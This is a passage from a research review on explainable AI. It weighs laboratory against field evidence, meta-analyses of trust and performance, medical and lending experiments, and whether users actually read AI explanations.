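The 69.1% figure for lay users includes some studies whose participants matched the intended users. Peters and Carman counted unspecified students and crowd workers as lay users, along with people in studies of products for the general public. Lay participants are the right choice for testing an app that explains film recommendations, for example. The scarcity of subject experts is harder to excuse, because researchers in the field so often justify their work by pointing to medicine and law.

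The last row is directly relevant to the argument. One of the reviewed papers stated that explanations "do not improve trust". Peters and Carman suggest writing that they "did not", which limits the claim to the people who took part. Their standard was strict, since they classed a paper as having broad conclusions if it contained even one broad sentence. But 127 of the 150 papers in this group gave no reason for their sample size. Among the quantitative studies, those with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the others, although they did when Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed.

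Reviews of narrower areas report similar findings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covered 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. Of these, 65 were experiments, two were interviews and one was a work sample, in which people do part of an actual job. Some of the 65 experiments may not have been artificial, since experiments can take place at work. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also relied almost entirely on laypeople and crowd workers.

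Sokol and Vogt (2024) observe in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers tend to reuse earlier papers' study designs, including questionable ones, and often neglect the context in which people would use an explanation. If ten experiments share a design, their agreement shows that the result is repeatable under that design, but it is much weaker evidence that the result would hold under a different one.

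Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the people and fairly well supported for the task. The surveys provide less evidence about time, feedback and organisation, which they did not count separately. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that researchers have not worked out how to fit them in, but this is expert judgement rather than measurement.

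### In defence of the laboratory

Psychologists have faced the charge of artificiality for much longer, and their best-known reply is *In Defense of External Invalidity* by Mook (1983). Mook argued that many experimenters do not intend to generalise from their laboratory to everyday life. They want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. Even an artificial result can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

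This defence suits some research on explanations well. An experiment with placebo explanations represents no real workplace, since no bank would install an AI that gave random reasons for its advice, but it is a good way to find out whether people respond to an explanation's content. Likewise, a single careful experiment in which explanations lead people to accept wrong advice refutes the idea that explanations can only help.

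Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding if they make the task easier than it would be in practice. If people with plenty of time, no distractions and a reward for accuracy still fail to spot an AI's mistakes with the help of its explanations, tired people with a queue of cases seem unlikely to do better. But a tired doctor knows much more about medicine than a well-rested crowd worker, and an explanation may be useful only to someone with that knowledge.

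Other defenders accept that laboratory results should generalise, and have checked whether they do. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, collected 21 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. These gave them 38 pairs of average effects, with one effect in each pair from laboratory studies and the other from field studies of the same topic, such as aggression, helping or memory. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field effects, and concluded that the laboratory had generally produced "truths, rather than trivialities".

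Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Leaving out one extreme case, the correlation was 0.71, almost the same as before. The total concealed large differences between fields, however:

| Field of psychology | Comparisons | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and organisational | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
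| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All fields | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation fell to 0.55. Anderson and colleagues' own data include an effect that changed direction between the laboratory and the field. People who ingratiated themselves with others, for example through flattery, received evaluations that were 0.38 standard deviations higher in laboratory studies but 0.07 lower in field studies.

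A high correlation means that topics with large effects in the laboratory tend to have large effects in the field, but it doesn't mean that the effects are the same size. If every field effect were exactly half the laboratory effect, the correlation would still be 1. Mitchell found no such general shrinkage. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.17 in both settings. But the differences between individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the laboratory result for any one topic could easily be wrong by as much as the size of a typical effect.

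Of the small laboratory effects, 22.7% changed direction in the field, compared with 6.1% of the medium ones and 2.6% of the large ones. This partly explains why findings from social psychology, which studied many small effects, held up poorly in the field.

Research on explanations is hard to place in Mitchell's table. Like industrial and organisational psychology, it concerns people at work. Mitchell suggests that laboratory findings in that field carry over well because researchers often try to recreate the workplace, but surveys of explanation studies say that researchers mostly fail to do this. Even in organisational psychology, experiments on performance evaluation carried over less well than those on other topics, as The Psychologist noted in its report on Mitchell's paper. Mitchell's comparisons also cover only subjects with enough research for a meta-analysis in both the laboratory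 and the field. Each effect is an average over many studies, so the quirks of individual experiments tend to cancel out, which cannot happen in a single loan game with a few dozen participants.

Mook's defence answers the claim that laboratory experiments are worthless, but it gives much less support to a paper that uses them to predict what will happen in a hospital. Mook excused researchers who did not intend to generalise, but most of the papers that Peters and Carman read did generalise. *Unjustified generalization* makes a related criticism of social psychology, that tightly controlled experiments can show that something can cause an effect, but not how much of the effect it causes in ordinary life. Its example is stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse on a test when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their group. The effect appears to be smaller in experiments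 that more closely resemble real high-stakes tests.

Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting", and that the standard depends on who will use the finding. A researcher deciding what to study next can reasonably act on a weak correlation between laboratory and field results, but even a strong one may be insufficient for an organisation about to spend heavily on a new programme.

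## Whether explanations raise trust or calibrate it

Supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will make people's trust in an AI both higher and better calibrated. But an explanation can raise trust without calibrating it.

### Trust ratings

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (given elsewhere in the paper as 0.194), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. The abstract calls this correlation moderate, but it is weak on the scale used in the results section. Differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038).

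If every study had compared two equal-sized groups, one with explanations and one without, this correlation would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In Sunny's loan game, that would be roughly a quarter of a point on the trust scale, about a fifth of the gap Sunny found.

The narrow confidence interval is for the average correlation across all the studies, but a bank wants to know the correlation in its own setting. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their estimate of how large those differences are, the true correlation in a particular setting could lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. Explanations might therefore be noticeably correlated with trust at one bank and almost uncorrelated with it at another.

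It is also unclear what went into the average. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Some of these may also have collected numbers, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they obtained correlations from them. They also class 17 of the studies as work on data governance and ethics, which researchers can study without showing anybody an explanation.

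The other 60 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. In some surveys, people rate both how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system may rate it highly on both, so a correlation between the two ratings does not show that adding an explanation would raise trust. If the average includes such correlations, it may overstate the effect of explanations.

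People can also trust a system for reasons that have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design an app that showed their carbon footprints. They appreciated the details of how the app calculated the figures, but they trusted it mainly because it was made by researchers rather than a profit-seeking company.

### Better decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines people's decisions rather than their attitudes. It covers 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between answers that were objectively right or wrong. It excludes experiments that asked participants to predict the AI's answer, which is a common proxy task.

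Haag reports standardised mean differences (SMDs). An SMD is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
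| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an AI's advice and explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person working alone about 64% of the time. They would outperform someone who had the advice without explanations between 52% and 53% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

Flaws in the experiments may account for part of even the small remaining effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist that covers problems such as poor randomisation, excluded participants and selective reporting. The benefit of explanations was largest in the studies with the most serious problems, although there were only four of these. Without those four, the SMD was 0.07 and the confidence interval included zero.

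The type of explanation made no clear difference. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and chance could explain these differences.

Haag notes that accuracy does not capture the calibration of trust, but accuracy is some evidence of calibration. If explanations usually led people to follow much more correct advice and much less incorrect advice, the SMD would be well above 0.09.

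Explanations could still change calibration a lot even if accuracy barely changes. For example, an AI might be right in 80 cases out of 100, and its explanations might make people more cautious. If they then reject four more of the right recommendations and four more of the wrong ones, they make as many correct decisions as before. But they follow right advice only 5 percentage points less often and wrong advice 20 points less often, so they tell the two apart considerably better. Calibration could also get worse while accuracy barely changes, so researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

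### When the AI is wrong

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, made 3,855 decisions. Each student read 15 short cases from a bank of exam questions and chose between five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and could divide the points again. About half also saw a written explanation of the recommendation. The model was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank, while the students had answered 61.7% of a set of practice questions correctly on their own.

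Khanna and colleagues paid the students according to how much weight they put on the right drug, and gave money to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, when the students did well. These stakes come closer to meeting Jacovi and colleagues' conditions for trust than those in most loan games.

| Average weight on the right drug after the advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
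| With an explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Because it was right much more often, the students gained 3.3 points on average. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more good than harm with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports effects in the same directions, with a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong.

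The averages include many cases in which the student and the AI agreed from the start. The effects were larger when they disagreed and one of them was right, the cases Schemmer and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. When the AI was right and the student's first choice was wrong, explanations raised the final weight on the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the AI was wrong and the student's first choice was right, explanations lowered that weight by about as much, from 35.7% to 21.3%.

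Another trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations made them less accurate. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit, but if there is none, a more accurate AI would reduce the harm from explanations without producing a gain.

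### Why an explanation can mislead

Khanna and colleagues account for their results with a model of how people should revise their beliefs. In terms of odds, it amounts to this:

final odds = first odds × 4μ/(1 − μ) × e^(λq)

These are the odds that the recommended drug is the right one, and μ is the AI's accuracy. The 4 is there because a mistaken AI could have picked any of four wrong drugs. In the last term, q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the reader responds to it. Without an explanation, the last term is 1.

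Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that drug B is right, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends B. The student should now put the chance at about 82%. An explanation persuasive enough to double the odds would raise the student's estimate to 90%. Without an explanation, the student would reach 90% only by believing that the AI was right 84% of the time.

If explanations of right and wrong advice seem equally good, they increase the odds by the same factor, and the student is no better able to tell which advice to follow. Khanna and colleagues argue that this is normal for language models, which write fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. They assume this in their model. If explanations of wrong advice seemed worse, q would be lower for them and explanations would help calibrate trust.

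Khanna and colleagues used the students' answers to estimate how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points too high. Students without explanations behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so explanations added only 4.3 of those points. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised this implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%.

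In half of the groups, the AI showed its uncertainty by giving its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the weight students put on the right drug by 6.6 points in these groups, compared with 3.1 points in the groups where it named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make misleading explanations more harmful, but the reported standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. Among students who saw an explanation, those given probabilities still put more weight on the right drug (11.6%) than those given a single recommendation (7.3%).

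The paper often calls its participants physicians, but they were students answering exam questions that each had one correct answer. A practising doctor could ask the patient another question, order a test or recognise from experience that a plausible reason doesn't apply. A larger study examines whether such knowledge helps people resist a misleading explanation.

### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work under another title in August 2026. Participants saw one of four displays: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

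Members of the public looked at 12 pictures and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them, which was close to its usual accuracy. The pictures were less typical, as half of them showed melanomas. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had the AI's help:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
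| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. A display that calibrated trust would have increased the gains and reduced the losses. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, gives about the same figures for written explanations in the published version, with a 13% gain and a 21% loss.

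Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They would therefore have made participants less accurate with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. The further drop with written explanations was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four displays were not.

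Three dermatologists graded the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations with low grades. This suggests that lay readers could not tell a good written explanation from a poor one, as Khanna and colleagues' account would predict. Xu and colleagues caution that their instructions to the language model may have made its explanations sound more confident. A more hesitant style might have been less persuasive.

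The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages, but the difference between the two displays was not significant.

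The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protected them, but the doctors started at only 11.5% accuracy and so had little to lose, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have shown no change in accuracy.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence. Xu and colleagues counted the participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right, and found more among the students than among the doctors. But this measure also counts people who would have misjudged the difficult pictures anyway, which students are more likely to do than doctors.

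The clearest sign of calibration was in the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement persisted when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist. Among members of the public, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. Only about 40 of the doctors saw written explanations, so the size of the doctors' improvement is uncertain.

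When participants see the AI's answer may matter too. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Each condition had an average of 19 doctors, so this is a difference of three or four people. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

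### When explanations do calibrate trust

Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, 19 of which examined explanations.

| Effect of explanations | Increase | No effect | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
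| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance with the AI (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The review's abstract states that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but only four of the ten studies found this. Atf and Lewis's average, which covers many kinds of users and systems, is therefore a poor guide to how explanations will affect doctors' trust. Counting studies is also imperfect, because it gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

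In two of the three studies in which trust fell, the explanations accompanied wrong advice from the AI, so a hospital would want trust to fall. Two other studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's correct advice.

Three studies found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging, and two found that clinicians accepted more correct advice when it was explained. One study found both effects, as Khanna and colleagues did.

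It is not yet clear why explanations sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but the user's knowledge is a likely factor. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts when the AI's recommendation was uncertain, but did not help non-experts. Experts can check the stated reason against the image or the patient's history, while beginners may have no evidence besides the explanation.

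The explanation must also contain something that the reader can check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with diagnoses from a language model. Step-by-step explanations of the reasoning improved the physicians' results by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses, which offers alternatives but no reasoning to check. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the physicians used the steps to find and correct the model's mistakes.

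A model's written reasoning may be useful even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. If it mentions a shadow in the left lung, a radiologist can look for the shadow. That check tests the diagnosis, but it would not reveal whether the model had relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark left by a particular scanner, and might therefore fail on the next patient.

Explanations designed around how a profession works have also had some success. In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, when it gave written reasons and marked the relevant regions of the image. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), found that balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising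 harmless lesions, was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an AI that gave no explanations. The explanations were therefore useful on the whole, but, as with Haag's averages, the gain does not show whether the dermatologists had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

The form of the explanation might also matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that show similar cases or refer to medical concepts, such as the irregular border of a mole. Attributions, usually heat maps in imaging, more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI but had less clear effects on their decisions.

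Haag found no such advantage for examples, but that analysis covered many kinds of tasks and participants, and a clinician may learn more from a similar case than a crowd worker does. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, so the advantage needs testing in larger trials.

Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial settings, even when the participants are doctors. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and two took place in working clinics. In 12 studies, the researchers wrote the AI's advice or otherwise controlled it.

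## Whether people read the explanations

In most experiments so far, an explanation appeared on the screen whether or not participants wanted it, and they had little else to look at. A loan officer with forty applications to finish by the evening can skip the explanation. So an experiment may accurately measure how explanations affect people who read them and still be a poor guide to what a bank's loan officers will do.

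Proxy tasks demand the most attention to explanations. In these tasks, participants usually guess what the AI will say instead of making the real decision. This is a reasonable test, since someone who can predict an AI's answers has presumably learned something about how it works. But the guess is hard to make without studying the explanation, whereas a loan officer can approve a loan without looking at one.

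### The same meals in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that this matters. It compared a proxy task with the decision it stood for, using the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong about six of them.

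In the proxy task, participants saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and guessed the AI's answer. In the actual task, they saw the meal, the AI's answer and an explanation, and judged the fat content themselves.

There were two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised and had fat content data for. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a careful participant could discover by comparing the photographs. In another, the list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

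The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The proxy task had 183 participants and the actual task had 102. In the actual task, 65 people saw explanations, 19 saw only the AI's answers and 18 worked without AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw twelve meals with each kind of explanation.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
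| Proxy task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers (the proxy task) trusted it more when it gave examples, while people who made the decision themselves (the actual task) trusted it more when it listed ingredients. The differences were small, 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but statistically significant. In direct comparisons, 58% of people in the proxy task said they trusted the AI that gave examples more, while 65% in the actual task chose the one that listed ingredients.

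Trust was also a poor guide to performance within the actual task. Participants trusted the rule-based AI more but corrected fewer of its mistakes. The AI that participants favoured in the proxy task was the better choice for the actual task, but a researcher could not have known this from the guesses, which were equally accurate with both AIs.

The difference was also hard to see in overall accuracy. Because the AI judged 75% of the meals correctly, the figures in the table imply that people were right about 74% of the time with examples and 73% with ingredients. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been right 70.5% of the time with examples and 64.5% with ingredients.

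Explanations improved decisions on average. Participants who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for those without AI. But anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%.

### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort, which people tend to avoid when they can. Participants in the proxy task rated the rule-based explanations as more demanding (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5). They had to study the explanations, so they preferred the kind that took less work.

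In the actual task, people could accept the AI's answer and move on. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so when the explanation was a list of ingredients, which would account for why they missed some of the AI's mistakes. The list may also have made the AI seem more competent, because producing it seemed to require thought.

This account fits the results, but the actual task did not test it directly, because nobody asked participants how demanding the explanations were or recorded whether they read them. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so they never had to wonder whether the AI was right.

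In an in-person study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues expected their results to match those of online participants who had done the same task. Instead, nine of the eleven said they trusted the example-based explanations more and eight preferred them, as in the proxy task. People have to think about an explanation to talk about it, so thinking aloud may have restored the attention that the proxy task demanded. If so, the method changes the normal behavior that researchers use it to study. However, graduate students may differ from crowd workers in other ways, and a split of eight to three could easily be due to chance.

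The online results are more reliable because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and reached the same main findings. But the participants were crowd workers judging pictures of food with a simulated AI, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. Following the AI takes almost no effort, so the researchers predict that many people will not bother with an explanation if checking it is as much work as doing the task alone.

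In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in difficult ones, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

A bank's loan officer has more to lose than a crowd worker, which is a reason to check the explanation, but also has less time for each case. A laboratory study with low stakes and unlimited time could therefore overstate or understate how much loan officers read the explanations.

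Researchers still use proxy tasks, though language models now sometimes replace the participants. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another model would classify short texts. Adding explanations improved the predictions only slightly. On several datasets, the language models were correct more than 70% of the time when given only a task description and the category names. Always picking the true category would have scored 50%, because the other model had misclassified half of the test items.

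To stop language models from answering from general knowledge, researchers can replace the categories' names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then one that gave away the hidden name, although it contained no information about how the model being explained worked. They caution that their results do not prove that the language models ignored the explanations. But proxy tasks are attractive mainly because participants have to use the explanation, and it is doubtful whether language models do even that.

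### How closely people look

People often read little of an AI's explanations when reading them is optional. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would read them. They analysed the answers of 283 people on Prolific, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's prediction and then decided again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw feature attributions as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

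Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case in the set. All the participants had already answered that case correctly, and the AI agreed with them. Some may have noticed the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues decided that failing the test did not mean a participant had been careless. Final decisions made in under two seconds were more accurate (75.1%) than those that took over 20 seconds (66.8%), perhaps because people spent longer on difficult cases.

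People spent only about half as long (54%) on the second decision when the AI had confirmed their first one. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the person and the AI have made the same mistake, the person is unlikely to find it in the explanation. An officer who agrees that an applicant is a poor risk may also never notice that the AI reached that conclusion for an unfair reason.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of changing were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect. The difference is smaller when expressed as probabilities. If 36% of people would change their answer without an explanation, 6.5 times the odds means that 79% would do so with a text, a little more than twice as many. The estimate for texts is very uncertain, with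 a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The text and bar chart groups also took part in a later round of the study, which used a differently built AI, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

Participants spent about four times as long on their second decision when they saw a text explanation as when they saw none, partly because a text takes time to read. The extra time did not necessarily improve their judgement. Participants with no experience of AI who saw texts switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. A text can evidently persuade people who have not used it to check anything, so making participants look at explanations for longer would not by itself calibrate their trust.

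Two experiments used eye-tracking glasses to record where hospital staff looked, and neither gave much evidence that professionals read explanations more carefully than other people do.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies, reviewed an AI's suggested changes to a nursing schedule. Each person reviewed six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. When reasons were shown, the median share of time spent looking at the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent looking at the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

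Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the staff treated the reasons as reassurance and checked the schedule less. The evidence for that is thin, because any extra text leaves a smaller share of looking time for the rest of the screen. It is more telling that three participants missed the reasons entirely, because thinking aloud in a quiet room should have made them more attentive than they would be on a ward.

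The other experiment took place in a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to choose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

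Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted how often the doctors' gaze rested on each part of the room (fixations), using data from the 19 doctors for whom the eye tracker worked. The AI's screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation itself. The average for each of the four explanations was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

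The doctors may not have needed the explanations to recognise an extreme dose. They still rated the explanations as useful, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at the explanations, so a hospital that asked its doctors whether they used them could get a misleading answer.

### Choosing not to know

People may also leave an explanation unread because they would rather not know what is in it. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) studied this with real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants acted as loan officers, helped by an AI that had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. In the registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned to recruit 2,500 participants from Prolific and let randomly selected answers determine what happened to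 the loans.

Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received one only if the loan was repaid. According to a summary by Altiorem, *Preference for explainable AI*, the fixed bonus was $0.50 and the conditional one $1.00. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many conditions, whether to see an explanation of it.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's lending experiment asked for the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more willing than the others to see the prediction but less willing to see the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation. This gap almost vanished when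 Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details.

Chan calls it willful ignorance when participants use the AI's prediction but avoid its explanation. The prediction helps them earn their bonus. The explanation might show that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being white, and they would then have to choose between the money and treating the borrower fairly. If they never read it, they can follow the AI with a clearer conscience. Participants who did learn that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation, so those who avoided the explanation had some reason to expect that reading it would cost them money.

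Avoiding an explanation differs from being inattentive to it. An inattentive officer skips the explanation because reading it takes effort, so a shorter one might help. An officer who avoids it objects to what it might reveal, so a clearer one could make the officer more reluctant to open it. Incentives can also work in opposite directions. Higher pay for correct answers made Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but their maze task did not require a choice between being correct and being fair. Paying Chan's participants for repayment created that choice. Researchers who want to add realistic stakes to an experiment therefore have to decide what to reward as well as how much to pay.

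Chan's second experiment found that people might also leave explanations unread because they misjudge when one would be useful. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate.

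This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the employment gap had caused the high rating, participants now had good reason to think the rating was too harsh. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning. Loan officers with their own knowledge of an applicant could make the same mistake and ignore an explanation when it would help them most.

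### What forced display hides

An experiment that puts the explanation in front of everyone combines two groups, the people who would have opened it and the people who would not. In a bank where officers have to click to see the explanation, only the first group sees it. If q is the share of officers who would open it, e₁ is its effect on them and e₂ is the effect it would have on the others, then

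average effect when everyone sees it = q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₂

average effect when officers choose = q × e₁

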